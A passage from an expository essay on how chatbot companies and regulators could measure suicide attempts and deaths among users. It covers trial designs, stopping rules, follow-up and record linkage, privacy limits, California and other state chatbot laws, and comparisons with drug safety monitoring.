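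A later, unplanned analysis was more favorable. It counted repeated attempts, including those that the patient or someone else had interrupted, and found a 58% lower rate with the therapy app among patients who had attempted suicide before. I would be wary of such a finding in any trial, and here the published counts also conflict. The paper reports that 20 people in the therapy group made an actual attempt, but it counts only 17 actual attempts among them.

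Bryan and colleagues could report the unwelcome result because they interviewed patients about suicide attempts. But 73 of the 339 patients never completed a follow-up, and the researchers say the trial was too small to compare deaths. A chatbot company that puts less effort into follow-up should expect to lose contact with many more of its users.

### Trials that leave suicidal people out

Researchers testing newer chatbots have been more cautious about whom they include. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot from Spring Health, the company behind VERA-MH, on 125 people for two weeks. They excluded anyone who had thought about suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks. Software still monitored every conversation for signs of danger, and clinicians read each flagged conversation within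 two hours. The software flagged ten people, none of whom needed a phone call. Symptoms of depression and anxiety fell, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the chatbot was responsible.

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT and no intervention in a three-week randomized trial with 147 participants. Both chatbot groups scored lower than the no-intervention group on one of two depression scales. The researchers excluded people in psychiatric treatment to reduce the risk of distress. They did not list suicidal thoughts as a reason for exclusion, and they relied on the two products' existing safeguards for emergencies. Their results do not cover suicide attempts.

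Leaving suicidal people out of a first test is reasonable, since a prototype may have faults that a team can find with less vulnerable users. The exclusion becomes a problem when the product goes on sale. Suicidal people can already use ordinary ChatGPT, and a trial that excluded them cannot show how the product affects them. The exclusion protects the trial's participants but leaves the risk with users whom nobody is monitoring.

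Recruitment can also fail. Harvard University's *Brief Interventions on Social Media to Reduce Suicide Risk (Intervention 3)* is the registry entry for a trial that compared usual treatment with the kind of intervention Koko had tested in 2017. The trial stopped because enrollment was too slow to reach its target. Koko had randomized 39,450 people in six weeks, without asking any of them about a trial. It is unclear from the entry whether the need for consent slowed enrollment, but a company that compares the two trials will be tempted by Koko's approach.

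### Whether asking about suicide does harm

One reason for excluding suicidal people is the fear that asking about suicide could cause or strengthen suicidal thoughts. The evidence is against this. In *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (2005), Gould, Marrocco and colleagues gave more than 2,300 high school students in New York State a survey either with or without questions about suicide. Students asked about suicide were no more distressed afterwards, and two days later they were no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Those with depression or a past attempt seemed slightly better off for having been asked. A 2014 review by Dazzi and colleagues covered 13 studies, none of which found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them.

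These studies measured distress and suicidal thoughts, which are common enough to compare in groups of this size, but they could not rule out a rare effect on suicide attempts. They support asking participants directly about suicide at enrollment and follow-up. But being asked once in a survey is very different from being asked in every chatbot reply, so the studies don't show that a chatbot can raise the subject any number of times without harm.

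### What different designs teach and risk

A company can randomize what users receive in several ways, and it generally learns less from the safer ones about which reply to use.

| Design | What the company could learn | Main risk to users |
|---|---|---|
| Two replies that experts approve | Which reply leads to fewer attempts | One group gets the worse reply |
| Staggered rollout of an update | The update's early effects | A harmful update reaches everyone before late effects appear |
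| Optional extra offer on top of the usual reply | Whether the offer helps | The offer may annoy some users or drive them away |

Comparing two approved replies addresses the dispute over repeated referral most directly. This design also most needs consent, because researchers deliberately give some users a reply that may turn out to be worse.

In a *staggered rollout*, everyone eventually gets the update, in random order. For example, a company might release a new version to a randomly chosen tenth of its users each week. The experiment adds little risk to a release that would have happened anyway, so the argument about updates fits this design best. But the first group gets the update only nine weeks before the last. The company could detect a change in attempts that appears within a few weeks, while an effect that takes six months to develop would be harder to detect, because every group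 would have had the update for months by then. Keeping a small random group on the old version for a year would solve this, provided experts still considered the old version acceptable.

With an *optional extra offer*, all users get the usual reply and a random half also get an offer, such as a message from a counselor the next day. Nobody loses anything they would otherwise have had, and people who dislike the idea can decline. The difficulty is that most people may do so. Suppose that 4% of users attempt suicide within a year, that the offer halves this risk for those who accept, and that 10% accept. The overall rate falls only from 4% to 3.8%, and the company would need about 147,000 users per group to detect the change. If everyone accepted, it would need about 1,140. (These numbers are invented.)

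The company could reduce the number by making the offer to everyone and randomizing only those who accept. It would then have to tell half of them that they won't get the help they just asked for. A waiting list would soften this but limit how long the company could compare the groups. Even if the experiment showed that an extra offer helps, it wouldn't show whether the usual reply should repeat a referral.

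### Why stopping rules need timely outcomes

A trial can limit harm through a *stopping rule*, which sets out in advance when to look at the results and how large a difference would end the trial. Fixing the rule in advance matters because repeated looks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a board tested for a difference at the usual 5% level at five evenly spaced looks, it would have about a 14% chance of finding one where none exists. The common remedy is to require very strong evidence at the early looks.

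Bryan and colleagues planned interim analyses after 31, 39 and 47 patients had attempted suicide. At the first analysis, the therapy app was so unlikely to prove better that the board recommended ending enrollment. By then two years had passed and 339 of the planned 391 patients had joined, so stopping early kept only 52 people from enrolling. The paper describes thresholds for stopping if the app was clearly better or had little chance of being better, but it gives no separate threshold for harm, which a company testing two replies would need most.

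For a chatbot, the delay before a company hears of an attempt could matter even more. Suppose that r users join a trial each week, half of them get the worse reply, that reply raises the risk of an attempt by Δ, and news of an attempt takes d weeks to arrive. Before the first report can reach anyone, the trial has already committed itself to about

½ · r · d · Δ

additional attempts. With 5,000 users a week, a 13-week delay and a risk one percentage point higher, that comes to 325. With a delay of one week it is 25. (These numbers are also invented.) The true figure would be higher in both cases, because the board needs many reports before it can tell a real difference from chance. If most attempts are never reported, it may not get enough of them at all.

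A company could enroll a small group and wait for its outcomes before enrolling more users. If that group had 1,000 users for each reply, with 40 attempts after one and 50 after the other, the board would learn almost nothing, because chance alone typically produces a difference of nine or ten. Several such rounds could take longer than the model stays in use.

Some decisions can be based on faster signals. If a reply contains dangerous information, a reviewer can stop the trial that day without waiting for anyone to be hurt. A board could also watch for changes in suicidal thoughts, which people can report within days, but the inpatient trial shows the danger of relying on this measure. Suicidal thoughts fell slightly more in the therapy app group than in the comparison group, but almost twice as many people in the app group attempted suicide. Neither difference was statistically significant,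 but a board that watched only suicidal thoughts would have had no reason to worry.

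## Ways to find out what happened to users

A company can call users to try to find out how they are doing. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) describes how clinicians did this for users of Sona, a chatbot for mental well-being. In the first phase, in April 2026, 624 adults filled in a depression questionnaire in the app. One question was how often in the past two weeks they had thought of being better off dead or of hurting themselves. Any answer other than "not at all" alerted the clinicians, which happened for 81 people. In July, another 650 people, all with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety, entered a second phase, in which a language model was also used to check each finished conversation for signs of suicidal thoughts. Over 30 days, the two methods produced 284 alerts about 172 people.

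On average, the clinicians began trying to make contact 11.2 minutes after an alert in the first phase and 11.5 minutes in the second, although the second figure covers only 91 of the 284 alerts. But they reached only 25 of the 81 people in the first phase (31%) and 73 of the 172 in the second (42%). Text messages, which they added in the second phase, accounted for 28 of that phase's 98 successful contacts.

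Detecting suicidal thoughts was easier than reaching the people who had them. In a separate set of conversations labeled by clinical experts, the language model flagged all 58 that contained active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 that showed no sign of a crisis.

Only one person told the clinicians about current suicidal thoughts, and the clinicians had at first failed to reach this person by phone, email or text. A month later, the person triggered another alert, didn't answer the phone, but replied to text messages and described concrete plans. The clinician contacted the county crisis service, which arranged a visit with the police. The person denied any intent to die and did not go to a hospital. If the second attempt at contact had also failed, the study would have recorded nobody in immediate danger.

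The app repeated the questionnaire after 30 days. In the first phase, 47 of the 81 people completed it, and 25 of them still reported such thoughts. In the second phase, 83 of the 133 people with a positive answer at the start completed it, and 38 still reported them. Around 40% of the people flagged at the start have no 30-day result. The questionnaire also covers only thoughts, so it can't show who attempted suicide.

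The app's own records provide a little of the missing information. Of the 56 people in the first phase whom clinicians never reached, 48 talked to Sona again, and 17 were still using it at least 30 days later. Those 17 were alive, but Glasner and colleagues caution that continued use does not show that someone is safe.

Follow-up calls to users of a general-purpose chatbot would probably reach fewer people. Sona's users had signed up for a study through online research platforms and provided emergency contacts, and the app had told them that a clinician might call.

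### Tracing a sample of silent users

Trying hard to reach every user who doesn't answer is expensive, but a company can do it for a small random sample of them. The survey statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this approach in 1946 for people who ignored mailed questionnaires.

In an invented example, a company contacts 10,000 flagged users a year after their conversations. Of these, 3,000 answer, and 2% of them report a suicide attempt. The company picks 350 of the 7,000 silent users at random and traces every one of them, through repeated calls, emergency contacts and public records. It finds that 8% had attempted suicide. Because the company chose the 350 at random, they represent all 7,000, so the estimate for the whole group is

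0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 8% = 6.2%.

The 60 attempts among the people who answered count once each, and the 28 in the sample count 20 times each because the sample included one in 20 silent users. A company that relied only on the people who answered would report 2%, with a margin of error of about half a percentage point. The weighted estimate has a wider range, roughly 4 to 8%, but it is centered on the right number.

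If tracing one person takes five hours, the sample requires 1,750 hours of work, or about a year for one full-time employee. Tracing all 7,000 would take 20 times as long.

This method could settle the dispute between Dr. Lee and Dr. Novak about users who disappeared after Reply A. A random sample of 350 of them would contain about 7 attempts if Dr. Lee is right and 35 if Dr. Novak is. Detecting smaller differences requires larger samples. If the company used the method for two replies, with numbers like those above, it could reliably detect a difference of about four percentage points between their overall attempt rates, but not a difference of one point.

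The estimate depends on finding nearly everyone in the sample. Suppose staff find only 280 of the 350 people, and 14 of those 280 (5%) had attempted suicide. Treating the 280 as the whole sample gives an estimate of 4.1% for all users. If the missing 70 include the other 14 people who attempted suicide, the full sample would still give 6.2%. Without any assumption about the missing 70, the rate could be anywhere from 3.4% to 17.4%, before allowing for chance. This range is 14 points wide, which is the share of users who were silent (70%) multiplied by the share of the sample that staff could not find (20%).

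If staff replace each person they can't find with the next name on the list, the original problem returns, because the sample again consists of people who are easy to find. An incomplete sample is still much better than no tracing, with which the range would run from 0.6% to 70.6%.

The timing of the calls matters too. Sona's clinicians called within minutes because they wanted to help, and their calls may have changed what happened next. A call a year later can't change whether someone attempted suicide during that year, so it doesn't distort the measurement. But people move and change their numbers, which makes them harder to find.

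Samples of this size are too small to study deaths. At the invented rate of 200 deaths per 100,000 users a year, a sample of 350 would usually contain one death or none over a year. It is better to search official records for deaths among as many users as possible.

### Check-ins, donated transcripts, records and reports

Companies and researchers could also use four other sources.

| Source | Who is covered | How long it takes | What it provides |
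|---|---|---|---|
| Later check-ins | Users who are alive and willing to answer | Hours to months | A rate among those who answer |
| Donated transcripts | People who agree to share their conversations, often after becoming ill | Weeks to years | Detailed cases |
| Health and death records | Users who agree and whose identity someone can confirm | Months to more than a year | A rate |
| Reports from families, clinicians and coroners | People whose chatbot use somebody discovers | Days to years | Cases |

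Researchers can use these sources to show that a reply caused an outcome only if they can also compare similar people who received different replies, ideally assigned at random.

*Check-ins* are the easiest to build into an app. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot's advice right after the conversation and again after a related event, such as when a booking confirmation arrives after they asked for travel tips. The extension then asks permission to share the browsing history from between the two ratings, which otherwise stays on the person's computer. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave a second rating for 71 of 182 conversations. When their trust in the advice changed, it usually fell.

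The tool covered topics such as shopping, travel and relationships. A suicidal crisis may not produce an email like a booking confirmation, and an extension that watched someone's email for a hospital bill would be very intrusive. A check-in message sent after a fixed time would be simpler. Koko sent one after five hours in its 2017 trial, and 41.3% of people responded. Check-ins can reveal attempts that people survived and are willing to report, but never deaths.

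*Transcript donation* can show how a crisis developed. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) proposes that clinicians file short reports when they suspect that a chatbot contributed to a patient's illness. They would also invite the patient to donate the conversations, which researchers would ideally link to hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm in the patient's health records. Participants could also join supervised experiments on, for example, how a chatbot should withdraw from a conversation.

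Morrin and colleagues hope to replace anecdotes with "denominators and effect sizes". Reports of suspected cases cannot provide these by themselves, because clinicians would report only people who had become ill. To calculate a rate, researchers would also have to enroll users before anything had happened to them and follow those who stayed well. Even without a rate, developers could search the donated transcripts for replies that came shortly before a patient got worse and test whether their current models still produce them.

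*Linkage* means joining a user's conversations to health or death records. It is the only one of the four that can cover deaths systematically. If the aim is to compare two replies, researchers don't need to read any conversations:

- Users agree to take part and give their name and date of birth.
- The company gives each user a random code. It sends the names and codes to whoever holds the health and death records.
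- It sends the researchers the codes and the reply that each user was assigned, but no names.
- The record holder looks up each person and sends the researchers the codes and outcomes.

The researchers can then calculate the attempt rate for each reply without knowing who anyone is, and the company never sees an individual's medical history. Suppose 4% of users attempt suicide within a year after one reply and 3.2% after the other (these numbers are also invented). The researchers would need about 8,500 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If one user in ten agreed to take part, the company would have to ask about 170,000 people.

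Health records miss the many attempts that never lead to medical care. If the records contained half of the attempts after each reply, the study would need about 17,300 people per group. If people who received one reply were more willing to go to a hospital after an attempt, that reply could look more dangerous even if it was safer.

Linkage is also slow. In the United States, approved health researchers can match people against the National Death Index, a federal database, but complete records for a year aren't available until many months after that year ends. The country has no single database of medical care, so researchers have to work with individual insurers and health systems, as Simon's group did. Linkage is easier in countries such as Denmark, where a national identity number connects health and death registers.

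*Reports from families, clinicians and coroners* can include deaths, but, like the press and court cases discussed earlier, only when somebody discovers that the person had used a chatbot. If coroners checked for chatbot use in every suicide in a region, they could report what share of the people who died had discussed suicide with a chatbot. To calculate a risk, they would also need to know how many people in the region had similar conversations and survived.

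### Why outcomes are hard to collect

Many accounts are practically anonymous. A company may have only an email address, and one person may use several accounts. The company could ask a random group of users to take part in safety research and to register their real identities if they agree. It could then compare their conversations with those of people who refuse, but it couldn't compare the two groups' outcomes.

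Privacy law adds further limits. A US hospital generally needs a patient's permission, or a waiver from a review board, to share identifiable records for research. European law gives health information special protection. A transcript can still identify the user after the account name is deleted, because people mention their friends, employers and towns. Morrin and colleagues therefore recommend using as little data as possible, storing identities separately and letting researchers work only in secure systems.

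Privacy rules can require companies to delete evidence of what happened to users. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) analyzes a California bill on children and chatbots as it stood in June. That version would have required companies to delete a child's chatbot conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. This would protect children from leaks and from having their confessions used against them. But a company that deletes a conversation after two days can't examine it if the child attempts suicide six months later.

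Users may also hide their distress if they expect someone to call. In an interview in *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who has had suicidal thoughts herself, explains that many people keep such thoughts secret because they fear judgment or losing control over their choices. Glasner and colleagues acknowledge that their warning about calls may have led some participants to underreport suicidal thoughts, and that some of those who didn't answer may have been avoiding the clinicians.

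If users stopped mentioning suicide, the chatbot would look safer but have fewer chances to help. In interviews, people Sona's clinicians had reached mostly appreciated the contact, but the researchers could not interview anyone who had avoided contact. The call surprised several interviewees, including some who remembered the warning. One wanted a separate page at sign-up saying plainly that someone might call.

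Glasner and colleagues suggest calling only people who appear to be in greater danger. Linkage avoids part of the problem, because users don't have to answer any questions after they join. It can't replace a crisis response, though, because it can't help someone in immediate danger.

Finally, a company may be better off legally if it doesn't know whether its replies harm users. If its own study showed that a reply led to more suicide attempts, families could use the study in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger. Frances calls OpenAI "unconscionable" for neglecting systematic surveillance of harm. Even a well-meaning company might hesitate to start looking for harm if the results could make it lose a lawsuit, while competitors that did less research didn't face that risk.

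An *independent data holder*, such as a university or public agency, could reduce several of these problems. It would keep the list that connects names to codes, link the records, and publish the results on a fixed schedule, whatever they were. Users might trust it more than the company, and the company could not quietly abandon a study that was going badly. But the company would still supply the list of users and the record of which replies they received, so somebody would have to check that both were complete.

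An independent holder would not remove the legal risk, because plaintiffs could also see the published results. Lawmakers could require every large company to take part, so that none put itself at a disadvantage by collecting outcomes. They could also prevent courts from treating the decision to collect outcomes as an admission of guilt. That protection would be much narrower than the liability shield Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to consider. A company that learned of a danger and did nothing should still be liable.

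### What laws and companies require or offer

California's law on companion chatbots, *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), requires companies to report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning on July 1, 2027. Each report must state how many crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year. It must also describe the company's procedures for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing its chatbots from giving certain replies about suicide. The reports may not contain anything else, including personal information about users.

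The reports therefore count referrals but will not show the state how many users mentioned suicide, accepted the referral or were later harmed. The number of referrals is also hard to interpret. If each recommendation counts as one referral, the persistence that Nepal and colleagues measured implies that Gemini 3.7 Flash would produce about 11 times as many referrals as Claude Opus 5.5 for the same number of users in crisis.

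An earlier version of the bill would have given the state slightly more information. According to the California Legislature's analysis, *SB 243*, it would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts among users and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself, and to undergo regular outside audits. The final law still requires companies to measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods" but not to report the results, and neither version required them to report what happened to users.

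In September 2026, California added a second law, SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that companies must determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that companies must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm and could be liable for failing to act.

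Under the June version of SB 1119, anyone could report a child-safety incident to the company and read other people's reports. Independent auditors would examine companies every year, and approved researchers could study anonymized totals from the audits. A California Senate press release also lists incident reports and mandatory audits among the bill's provisions. Incident reports could reveal more cases, including deaths. Anonymized totals could show how often companies break the rules, but researchers could not connect them to what happened to particular children.

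*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, comes closest to addressing repeated referrals. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after receiving crisis resources, the chatbot must provide "additional intervention" based on clinical best practice. A company could comply by repeating the referral or by trying something else.

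Some companies now offer to alert a person the user knows. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult user choose another adult as a trusted contact, who must accept the role. If automated monitoring detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact receives a short message that gives the general reason, without quoting the chat, and encourages them to check in with the user.

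The feature may help people and could also provide information about outcomes. OpenAI doesn't describe any way for the contact to report back. With the user's permission, the company could ask the contact a month later whether the user was safe and had received help. Unlike the user, the contact could report a death. The contact might not know about an attempt, though, and the feature can't cover people like Sophie Rottenberg unless they are willing to let somebody know.

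### How regulators monitor drug side effects

Drug regulators have long collected reports of harm that appears after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, a manufacturer that learns of a serious and unexpected side effect must report it to the FDA within 15 days. Doctors and patients can also send reports. Unlike California's chatbot reports, which will cover only what the company did, these reports describe what happened to the patient.

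Like news reports of deaths after chatbot conversations, these drug reports don't give a rate or prove a cause, so regulators look for unusual patterns. Suppose suicidal behavior appears in 10% of the reports about one drug and 2% of those about similar drugs. The difference would be a reason to investigate, but publicity could also cause it, as may have happened with antidepressants after the *Panorama* documentaries. A chatbot regulator could compare versions of a model in the same way if each report named the version.

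The FDA can investigate further because insurance and medical records show both a patient's prescriptions and any later hospital stays. In its Sentinel system, insurers and health systems keep their own data, run the analyses the FDA requests and send back mostly summary results. Insurers don't know which chatbot a patient used or whether it repeated a referral, so a similar system for chatbots would need chatbot companies to contribute their logs. It would also have to work quickly, because a company may replace a model within months, while a drug stays the same for decades.

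A duty to report known harm also has a weakness, because companies that learn less about harm have less to report. The FDA can partly overcome this by requiring a manufacturer to study a drug's safety after approval. Lawmakers could similarly require large chatbot companies to trace a random sample of users who had mentioned suicide. For each major version of a model, the companies would publish the suicide attempt rate and the share of the sample they could not find.
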